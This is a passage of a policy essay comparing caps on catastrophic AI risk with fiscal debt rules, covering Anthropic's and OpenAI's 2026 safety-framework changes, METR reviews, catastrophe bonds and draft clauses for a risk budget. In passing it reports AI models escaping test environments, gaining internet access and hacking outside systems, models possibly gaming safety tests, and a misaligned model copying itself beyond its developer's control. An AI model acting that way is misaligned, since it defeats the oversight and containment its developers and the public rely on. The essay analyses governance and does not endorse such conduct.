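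The safety goals that Anthropic published alongside version 3.0 are not binding. The company promises only to report its progress and to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. This arrangement resembles Jonung and Debrun's proposal for fiscal rules without fines, and the early results are encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it did not have to give up a product to reach the goal.

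### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from December 2023. The company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

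In April 2025 OpenAI added its own clause about competitors, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards must remain more protective.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. If a competitor releases an unprotected model that adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, a second unprotected model might add only 0.01, because attackers can already use the first, and a third might add even less. The second and third developers could each truthfully say they had barely changed the total risk. Once all three models are available, no developer can reduce the risk much by restoring its own safeguards, so the exception would be hard to end.

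However, OpenAI slowed down when a model first came close to the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development, and would slow the work until the right safeguards were ready (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). By 18 August it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and decided to rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

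OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The limit held, but OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. A July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)). OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to this incident. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

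OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out controls for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. The company was still writing the framework that would turn such practices into rules.

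These changes tightened the safeguards, whereas most of the fiscal revisions since 1969 loosened limits. One plausible reason is that a model escaping its test environment harms the company itself, through stolen secrets, lawsuits and lost customers. Developers have less reason to tighten a limit when most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just under double the earlier pace and a higher figure described as plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

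In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the February report, which it thought did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

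METR also spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). A threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range, so the choice of method can decide whether a company has crossed it, which is also a weakness of limits on the structural deficit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the choice of method.

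Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its stock market listing. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

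Anthropic therefore declared the crossing before it had clearly observed one, the opposite of what one would expect from the old incentive. Defenders of version 3.0 can take this as evidence that a company is more candid when candour does not oblige it to stop. Critics can reply that the declaration was easy because it had few consequences. Both are probably right. A company about to sell shares can also be sued for misleading investors, and that risk may have mattered more than anything in the policy.

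Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold does not require a pause. Anthropic's plan for this stage includes ambitious security projects, complete records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published Risk Reports. An outside review is required if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Because Anthropic based its declaration on future models, the declaration alone may not have required a review.

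On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model follows human intentions and values). It could extend the delay in January. More than a hundred employees were moving from building models to safety work, joining dozens who had already moved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident. The company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, so investors do not always punish caution, at least when the delay is only six weeks.

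In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law that would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly short. Over six generations of models, such waits would add up to twelve weeks, and Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model during each one.

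In the same year, OpenAI paused under a written requirement and Anthropic paused nine months after removing one. A cautious developer may hold back even without a rule, just as some governments keep deficits small without one. But Anthropic chose the length of its own pause and can end it at any time, including when a competitor gets ahead.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU have adopted rules under which frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but these rules do not stop a developer from weakening its limits. As enacted in 2025, California's law (SB 53) lets a large developer choose its own thresholds but requires it to follow the framework it publishes. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

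The law was in force throughout 2026, and Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than five months. The company keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. It can therefore rewrite the policy in which it had promised to pause without necessarily changing the document that the law covers.

No law obliges Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, but its reporting has firmer legal support. Williams and Freund observe that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly what California and the EU already expect developers to give regulators. If Anthropic stopped publishing the reports, it would probably still have to provide much of their content.

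## Where the comparison between debt and catastrophic AI risk fails

A developer that relaxes its own risk threshold acts much like a parliament that raises its own debt ceiling. But most of the differences between debt and catastrophic risk make an AI risk limit harder to keep than a fiscal rule, though a few make it easier.

### Nobody can count the risk

Governments argue about the output gap, but officials can count a deficit in euros once the year is over, and everyone can eventually see the total debt. Nobody ever observes the probability of an AI catastrophe, and even a decade without one provides very little evidence about it.

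Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats a frontier safety framework as a measurement model, which infers something unobservable from observable evidence such as test scores. A good measure is valid (it reflects what it is supposed to reflect) and reliable (different assessors get the same result). Measures of public debt meet both standards fairly well, but measures of catastrophic AI risk meet them poorly. Risks are also harder to add up than debts. Two debts of 5 billion make 10 billion, but Kasirzadeh points out that attackers may be able to cause a disaster by combining several models that are each safe on their own.

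Honest estimates of catastrophic AI risk can differ by much more than a factor of ten. In one exercise, 22 AI specialists and forecasters worked together to find the questions behind their disagreement about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Spread evenly over 75 years, those figures are about 0.3 per cent and 0.0016 per cent a year. If the cap were 0.1 per cent a year, the risk would be about three times the cap by the first estimate and about a sixtieth of it by the second.

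Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". The company rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because the safeguards would stop one. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

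Anthropic and its reviewers chose the word "low" for different reasons, and it could mean a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. If all developers together were capped at 0.1 per cent, Anthropic alone would use the whole allowance at the lower figure and ten times the allowance at the higher one.

Better access would narrow such disagreements but not end them. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. When METR later examined Anthropic's research in much more depth, it found that much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations. Even the state of existing safeguards can be uncertain. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so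 its previous rating of that risk had been too favourable.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks most companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests. This measurement problem is probably the difference from debt that most damages the case for an AI risk budget, because a developer that has exceeded its cap can nearly always find a defensible estimate that puts its risk below the cap.

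### Repaying an overshoot

An AI regulator could record overshoots in an account like the Swiss one and require developers to offset them by taking less risk later. A developer that took a 1 per cent risk this year and none for the next nine would have about the same ten-year total as one that took 0.1 per cent every year. But if the catastrophe happened in the first year, taking no risk afterwards would not reverse it.

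If a developer exceeds its risk budget and no catastrophe follows, it is hard to make the developer repay the excess by taking less risk later. A government that repays debt benefits from a lower interest bill, but the developer has no lasting damage to repair. Holding back would reduce future risk, but no more than it would for a developer that had never exceeded its budget. The main reason to insist on repayment is to deter others. Deterrence was also the only reason for fining Spain in 2016, and EU ministers did not find it sufficient.

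Some AI failures are reversible, and Anthropic argues separately about these and the irreversible ones. For reversible threats, it expects that a misaligned model would usually make several attempts, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff could then step in. If monitoring had a 30 per cent chance of catching any one attempt, its chance of catching at least one in ten would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. But if the first attempt is enough, because the model has copied itself to computers the company doesn't control, the chance of catching it in time is only 30 per cent.

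Supporters of a cap on AI risk have a better argument than supporters of a debt limit, because human extinction is irreversible, while a finance minister can promise in good faith to repay when the economy recovers. On balance, though, an AI limit is harder to keep, because a developer that takes too much risk will most likely see nothing happen and conclude that the cap was too strict, whereas a government that borrows too much usually sees its interest costs rise.

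### Emergencies that call for caution

A recession is a good reason to borrow more, so the pressure to loosen a fiscal rule is greatest when the rule is most painful. An AI emergency is usually a reason to take less risk. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after their AI agents hacked outside systems in 2026. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) lists Demis Hassabis of Google, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among the industry leaders who joined calls to "pace" the frontier. He thinks they were responding to bad publicity, in which case their interest may fade with it. Even so, the crisis created pressure for tighter limits, which is rare in the fiscal record.

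The exception is when the emergency is a competitor's progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic once commented that "you can't do safety from second place". In the same exchange, Amodei defended the company's policy changes as necessary flexibility. His underlying argument is that a careful company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. To support this, he could point to costly decisions such as strict filters against biological weapons.

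The argument is coherent, but it makes keeping up with competitors a safety goal, so every breakthrough by a rival justifies more risk. Breakthroughs in this industry are much more frequent than recessions. People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If a foreign company's model broke into a power grid, some people would want to stop similar work at home, and others would want to speed it up for defence. After an accident, an AI limit should be easier to keep than a fiscal rule, but in a close race it should be harder.

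### Whether investors could price AI risk

Lenders charge a government more when they doubt that it will repay, and Friedrich Merz named Germany's credit rating as his limit on borrowing. AI developers face no comparable charge for risk. Ordinary insurers can't easily set one, because they lack the long record of losses needed to calculate premiums and because one disaster could cost more than an insurer's entire capital.

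AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and an AI developer would pay them a yearly coupon. If a specified AI disaster occurred, the investors would lose their money, which would go towards the damage. Developers with poor safety practices, as rated by an independent index, would pay a higher coupon.

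The article estimates that investors would lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is new and hard to model. The coupon would therefore be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. But Saeri and colleagues counted financial losses as catastrophic in their survey only above $100 billion, so even $5 billion would cover at most a twentieth of such a loss.

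The incentive would be modest too. A developer with $100 million of cover and a multiple of five would pay $12 million a year, or $24 million if its expected losses doubled. According to the same article, the leading companies already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so another $12 million would hardly change their plans. A published price might matter more than the payment, because regulators and journalists could follow it. Weak demand for the bonds could also be a warning, although investors might stay away only because an AI disaster would reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time.

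Someone would also have to define the disaster that triggers payment. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, allows quick payment, but the real disaster may take another form. Using the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about blame, but makes each developer pay for the others' failures, which recreates the common-pool problem.

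None of this works for extinction, because an investor who expects to be dead does not care which asset would have paid more. Let p be the yearly chance of a disaster that the bond covers, e the chance of extinction, r the return on a safe investment and c the coupon. The safe investment is worth having only if people survive, so its expected value is (1 − e)(1 + r). The bond also requires that no covered disaster occurs, so its expected value is (1 − p − e)(1 + c). An investor who only wants to match the safe return will ask for

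1 + c = (1 − e)(1 + r) / (1 − p − e).

With p at 2 per cent and r at 3 per cent, the coupon is 5.1 per cent if there is no risk of extinction and 5.3 per cent if the risk is 10 per cent a year. Doubling the risk of a covered disaster to 4 per cent, with no risk of extinction, would raise the coupon to 7.3 per cent. The coupon therefore responds far less to the risk of extinction than to the risk of disasters that leave someone to collect the money. A serious fear of extinction might raise interest rates generally, since people would have less reason to save, but the increase would not apply specifically to the developer responsible.

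AI Frontiers suggests that the bonds would also make extinction less likely by encouraging better safety practices. That is plausible if the same safeguards prevent both extinction and lesser disasters, but the bonds' price would not be evidence that they do. For the most extreme risks, an AI limit would have to hold without the market pressure that sometimes restrains governments.

### Binding companies and binding states

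A parliament that adopts a debt limit has to police itself, whereas a state can impose a limit on AI companies by law. This is the clearest advantage of an AI risk budget, and the Italian towns' response to a rule imposed by their national government suggests that it matters. AI risk also threatens people who can vote now, while part of the cost of public debt falls on people too young to vote or not yet born. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for acting.

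The advantage shrinks if companies help to write the limit, because even a company that sincerely wants regulation may prefer rules that leave it some freedom to act. A draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress was leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no new law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that it set an extremely high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, but pointed out that the company had supported California's SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

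No authority could fine the United States or China for exceeding a risk budget. Even the EU's finance ministers, whose countries share a currency and a court, failed to punish one another. The LessWrong post *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Cotra also thinks safety standards will probably have to apply internationally. Until they do, a national regulator will come under pressure to loosen its cap whenever its government believes another country is ahead.

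### Annual budgets and monthly models

Parliaments usually set budgets once a year, and a country's finances rarely change drastically in between, but AI models can change much faster. Anthropic's August report described its models as they stood on 15 July. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues appeared 97 days after that date, and the METR review of the section on automated research appeared 113 days after it. Four days after the METR review, Anthropic was describing a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. A regulator that waited for outside reviews would usually be judging the previous generation of models. A one-year exemption, which is short for a fiscal rule, could cover several generations.

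Forecasts also go out of date quickly. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly become much more powerful.

Once an AI developer decides to get back under its limit, it can do so much faster than a government, because it can stop a training run in a day, while reducing pension spending may take years. The delay in measuring risk probably matters more than this advantage, since a developer has no reason to stop until someone knows that it has exceeded the limit.

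### Carbon budgets and central banks

Britain's carbon budgets are in some ways a closer precedent than any fiscal rule. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government sets a legal cap on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years in advance and with advice from an independent committee. Like an AI risk budget, the cap is cumulative and restricts a harm that people impose on others. The government can borrow from the next period, but only up to 1 per cent of that period's budget. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, covering 2008 to 2022, which is a better record than most fiscal rules have.

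Officials can estimate emissions in tonnes after the fact, so carbon budgets avoid the hardest problem of an AI limit. Britain's early budgets were also fairly easy to meet, because power companies were closing coal plants and two deep recessions cut energy use. Later budgets require many more households to replace their boilers and cars. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which a simple majority in Parliament could do. The record so far resembles that of the American budget rules in the 1990s, which Congress kept while the economy made this easy.

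Central bank independence is a more serious rival. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet an inflation target that the government chooses. This addresses the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, because unelected officials gain little from surprise inflation. Central banks also rely on estimates of things they cannot observe, such as the output gap, as an AI regulator would have to.

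Central banks are probably the better model for who should decide. But their success depends partly on feedback. Statisticians publish inflation every month, so when British inflation passed 11 per cent in 2022, everyone could see that the Bank of England had missed its target. An AI regulator that was far too lenient might look successful for decades, while a strict one would seem to impose costs for nothing. Politicians would be tempted to replace the strict one or narrow its powers. Even established central banks face such pressure. In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve.

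Carbon budgets are also too recent to have failed many times. Fiscal rules have failed hundreds of times, in rich and poor countries and under every kind of government, so they remain the better evidence of how people loosen a limit they have come to dislike.

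## How an AI risk budget could be made harder to loosen

A cap on AI risk should be possible to loosen, because a pandemic or a war might justify taking more risk for a time, but it would restrain nobody if its makers could loosen it whenever they liked. Economists have studied this trade-off between commitment and flexibility for more than thirty years, mostly for central banks and government budgets, and several of their results are relevant to an AI risk budget.

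### Limits that bend at a price

One solution is to allow overrides but penalize them. Suppose a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and can dismiss the banker only by accepting some political damage. In an ordinary recession, dismissal isn't worth the damage, so the banker can keep inflation low. In an extreme recession it would be, so the banker, foreseeing this, gives way just enough to keep the job. The greater the damage from dismissal, the worse a recession has to be before the banker gives way, and if dismissal does no damage, even a minor inconvenience is enough.

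A limit is harder to design when only the government knows how much it needs to spend. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) looks for the best limit in that case. Its main model concerns a person tempted to save too little, but the paper also applies it to governments that value public spending more than citizens do. Let θ be the true need for spending, with an average of 1, and let β be the weight the government gives the future relative to the weight citizens give it. A government with need θ spends what citizens would want if the need were θ/β. If β is 0.8, it treats every need as 25 per cent greater than it is.

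If outsiders could verify θ, the rule could simply list the right spending for each case. Since they can't, the best rule in the model always holds down the highest claims, and under a wide range of assumptions about θ it is a simple cap. The cap binds whenever need exceeds θₚ, where

θₚ / β = E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ].

The left-hand side is the need for which citizens would choose exactly the capped amount. The right-hand side is the average true need among the cases that reach the cap. So the cap allows the spending that suits the average case that reaches it. If need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 and β is 0.8, then θₚ is 1. The cap binds half the time and allows the spending that suits a need of 1.25, which is too little when need is greater. If β is 0.5 or lower, the cap always binds and the government has no discretion.

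Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the paper's results and showed that the best rule can sometimes include "money-burning", a penalty from which nobody gains. The link between bias and discretion is still useful for AI. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm it risks has, in effect, a β of 0.1, which suggests that it should not decide for itself when to exceed a cap. (That is an inference, since the model is about spending.)

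A cap can also let voters decide on exceptions, as many American states and towns do with taxes and spending. In *Optimal Fiscal Limits*, Coate (2014) models a voter and a politician who wants to spend much more. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent of the community's income and, after a harsh winter, the voter would like 23. The politician proposes 26. The voter is indifferent between 26 and 20, since both are 3 points from 23, and accepts. The override leaves the voter no better off than the limit did. In *Optimal fiscal limits with overrides*, Coate and Milton (2019) found that voters can gain if the constitution also limits what the politician may propose.

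All of this assumes that the politician obeys the rule. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) models a government that can always break its deficit limit. Society can respond only with a penalty that has a maximum size and hurts society too. Under the paper's assumptions, the best rule is a limit with no penalty below it and the maximum penalty above it. If the maximum penalty is small, the limit has to be looser. If very large shocks are rare, it is better to accept a breach during such a shock than to loosen the limit for every year, so a breach does not always mean the rule is bad.

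Halac and Yared write in the working-paper version that if nobody outside the government can impose a penalty, a rule has to enforce itself, and the penalty for a breach is a period of overspending. Chile came close to this when its government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next government kept ignoring it. The AI equivalent would be to punish one developer's breach by letting everyone take more risk for a while, which seems a good reason to want an outside enforcer.

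### Declaring and ending an emergency

The draft clauses below are inferences from these models and the fiscal record, except where a named source proposes them. They assume one national regulator, a cap of 0.10 per cent a year for all developers combined, and an independent risk office that makes the estimates, as a fiscal council does.

In Germany a governing coalition could declare an emergency with its own votes, and it took a court case brought by the opposition to stop it from storing the emergency credit. An AI cap could keep the court case and raise the majority:

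> Only parliament may suspend the cap, by a vote of three fifths of its members, after the risk office has published its estimate of the added risk. A quarter of the members may ask the constitutional court to review the decision. A simple majority may end the suspension at any time.

The last sentence is included because Germany's two-thirds requirement now protects the defence exemption as firmly as it once protected the debt brake. This procedure may be too slow in an emergency. If attackers were using a new software flaw to shut down hospitals, the hospitals would need a defensive model within days. The regulator could have the power to approve a single release for two weeks, but a model can spread widely in that time, so parliament might not vote until after it had spread.

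The conditions for loosening an AI risk budget matter as much as the majority required to loosen it. The EU kept its borrowing limits suspended through 2023 partly because a downturn might come, and the US Congress exempted emergencies without defining them.

> An emergency is an event that is already causing deaths or serious damage, that the developers who would benefit from a looser budget did not cause, and whose harm the models in question are likely to reduce within a year. A competitor's progress does not count as an emergency.

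This would exclude some real emergencies. A new virus that has infected fifty people in one city would not qualify, although that may be when a model that helps design vaccines is most useful. The best cap in Amador and colleagues' model also excludes some people in genuine need, so such losses do not prove that a rule is bad. But a parliament that has lived through a pandemic may well decide that this loss is too great.

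The EU's suspension of 2020 had no end date and lasted almost four years. An AI suspension could have one from the start, and a maximum size:

> A suspension applies to named models, raises the ceiling to no more than 0.15 per cent a year and ends after 90 days unless Parliament renews it by the same majority. When it ends, developers must withdraw the models or bring them under the normal cap.

The maximum of 0.15 per cent applies Coate and Milton's result. Without that maximum, a minister could make parliament choose between 0.10 per cent, which is too little in an emergency, and 0.30 per cent, which is far too much. The end date is easier to get around, because companies that expect a renewal will build products on the emergency models, making it more expensive to let the suspension lapse.

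### Working off an overshoot

Switzerland's compensation account obliges parliament to make up for past overshoots, whereas the US Congress repeatedly set its PAYGO balances to zero. An AI risk budget could include a similar account:

> The risk office records every overshoot. While the account is in deficit, the ceiling is 0.08 per cent a year instead of 0.10. Risk below 0.10 per cent reduces the deficit but never builds up a credit.

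Suppose the total risk is 0.13 per cent in the first year and 0.15 per cent in the second, and the risk office establishes both figures at the end of the second year. The entries compare each year's risk with the normal cap of 0.10 per cent.

| Year | Ceiling | Estimated risk | Entry | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
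| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Over the first six years the cumulative risk is 0.60 per cent, the same as if developers had kept to the cap throughout. Without the account it would be 0.68 per cent.

So far the account works as it does in Switzerland. But once the first two years have passed without a catastrophe, the only reason to lower the ceilings because of the overshoot is to deter the next one. The lower ceilings do reduce the risk over the next four years from 0.40 to 0.32 per cent, but that reduction would be just as valuable if developers had never overshot.

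Deterrence may be reason enough for a deficit of 0.08, but not for a much larger one. If developers took a risk of 1 per cent in one year, they would be 0.90 over the cap and would need 45 years at 0.08 to work it off. Nobody would enforce that, just as nobody would carry out the American cuts of 1990, and nobody could enforce it after an irreversible catastrophe. Large overshoots therefore need a limit that operates beforehand:

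> If the estimated risk for the current year reaches 0.20 per cent, the developers responsible stop training and withdraw models until the estimate is back below the ceiling.

Repayment makes more sense when the risk is ongoing. If the overshoot came from a model that remains in use and adds 0.03 points every year, withdrawing it lowers future risk, much as repaying a debt lowers future interest. But if thieves have copied the model, its developer can't withdraw the copies. The 0.03 points then count against the cap every year, leaving 0.07 for everything else.

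A compensation account also assumes that the pressure behind an overshoot will pass, but pressure from competitors can last for years. In the model in Halac and Yared's *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (2012), the best rule for persistent shocks relaxes discipline after a bad shock and restores it after a mild one. A compensation account does the opposite, tightening the limit just after a bad year, when the need may still be high. However, under Halac and Yared's rule, a long run of bad shocks can push a government to the highest debt it can carry. A country can survive that, though with hardship, but it would be reckless to rely on surviving a catastrophe. The compensation account therefore looks like the better choice for AI risk, even though it will sometimes be too strict.

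### What counts against the cap

Governments have moved borrowing out of sight of their rules through Britain's private finance deals and Germany's special funds. A cap on AI risk would need to reach the places where developers could move theirs:

> The cap covers training, internal use and release by developers and their contractors, at home and abroad, including work for the government. No system is exempt because of its purpose.

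Defence ministries would probably never accept a civilian office inspecting secret military systems, and a government that had signed a clause allowing this might exempt all such systems, without limit, in the first crisis. It might be wiser to give military systems a separate allowance from the beginning, with a fixed size and an end date, like Germany's 2022 army fund.

The cap also needs to apply to something the regulator can observe. The EU's experience with the output gap suggests that governments will dispute an estimate if the outcome depends on it. For AI, the amount of computing used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations, is easier to observe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requiring approval and monitoring between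 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaving smaller runs alone. This is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find.

The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer on "if-then commitments" uses tests of what a model can do, as frontier safety frameworks do. It calls a capability that requires new safeguards a tripwire. The ideal test would have novices try to make a biological weapon with the model's help, which is obviously out of the question. Developers therefore use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and the commitment can apply as soon as a model comes near the tripwire. A risk budget could combine the two measures:

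> Each January the risk office publishes the charge, in hundredths of a point, for every combination of training compute, test results and safeguards. The charges stay fixed for the year, and developers may not substitute their own estimates.

These charges would match the real risk less well over time. Scher and colleagues point out that as algorithms improve, the same amount of computing produces more capable models, so a fixed threshold gets looser without anyone changing it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Anthropic's illustrative rate, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years to stop equally capable models. Developers would also design models to score just under each line. The IFS describes similar behaviour in Britain, where governments usually spend any room that a better forecast gives them under their borrowing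 limit. Fixed charges are still easier to defend than a fresh estimate for each model, because a developer has to dispute them before it knows which of its models they will delay.

### Changing the cap and punishing a breach

Germany loosened its debt brake in little more than a week, using a parliament that voters had already replaced. Swiss voters, by contrast, would have to approve any change to the constitutional part of theirs. Delay may be the simplest protection for an AI cap:

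> Raising the cap, narrowing the definition of catastrophe or lowering the charges requires a majority in two successive parliaments, with an election in between. No such vote may take place while the account is in deficit. Tightening the rules requires only one vote.

The ban on voting during a deficit resembles the IFS's advice that Britain restore its credibility before replacing its fiscal rules, because lenders would see a change now as an excuse to borrow more.

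A cap that is much too strict would be very hard to correct under this clause. Informed people's estimates of the danger differ more than a hundredfold, so the first cap could easily be wrong and might hold back several generations of useful models until an election. Because tightening is easier, a narrow majority frightened by one accident could impose limits that a larger majority could not lift for years. Opponents would foresee this and fight harder against adopting the cap.

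The choice of sanction has a similar difficulty. EU ministers never collected a fine for an excessive deficit, in part because the fine would have added to the deficit. A fine on a company is different. It takes money from shareholders and gives it to the public, so most of it is not a loss to society. Halac and Yared note that their all-or-nothing penalty is best only because it hurts society as well. If a penalty hurt only the offender, and could be large enough, graded penalties would do better. That supports a charge that rises with the overshoot:

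> A developer pays 1 per cent of its yearly revenue for each thousandth of a point above its allowance, without any further decision by the regulator. A developer that conceals a test result must stop training until inspectors have checked its safeguards.

A developer that exceeded its allowance by a hundredth of a point would thus lose a tenth of its revenue. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns, in discussing promises between countries, that sums that seem very large today may seem trivial if powerful AI makes the economy grow enormously. Tying the charge to revenue guards against this problem, though a company that expected to dominate the world economy might still pay gladly.

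Heavier penalties for loosening a cap make politicians less willing to adopt one, so they are not an easy remedy. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, reach this conclusion about governments that promise to hold a fixed exchange rate. Stronger promises carry heavier penalties for breaking them, which is a key reason why policymakers avoid making them. A parliament choosing between a cap with mild penalties and no cap should probably adopt the cap and raise the penalties later.

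### When a competitor ignores the limit

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote exceptions into their policies for the case where a competitor takes more risk. To see what such an exception does, take five developers with an allowance of 0.02 per cent a year each, and suppose one of them, in another country, takes 0.10. These are the totals if the risks simply add up:

| What happens next | Risk from the other four | Total risk |
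|---|---|---|
| The other four keep to their allowances | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Each of the four may go up to 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| The four match the fifth | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Governments hold all five to 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

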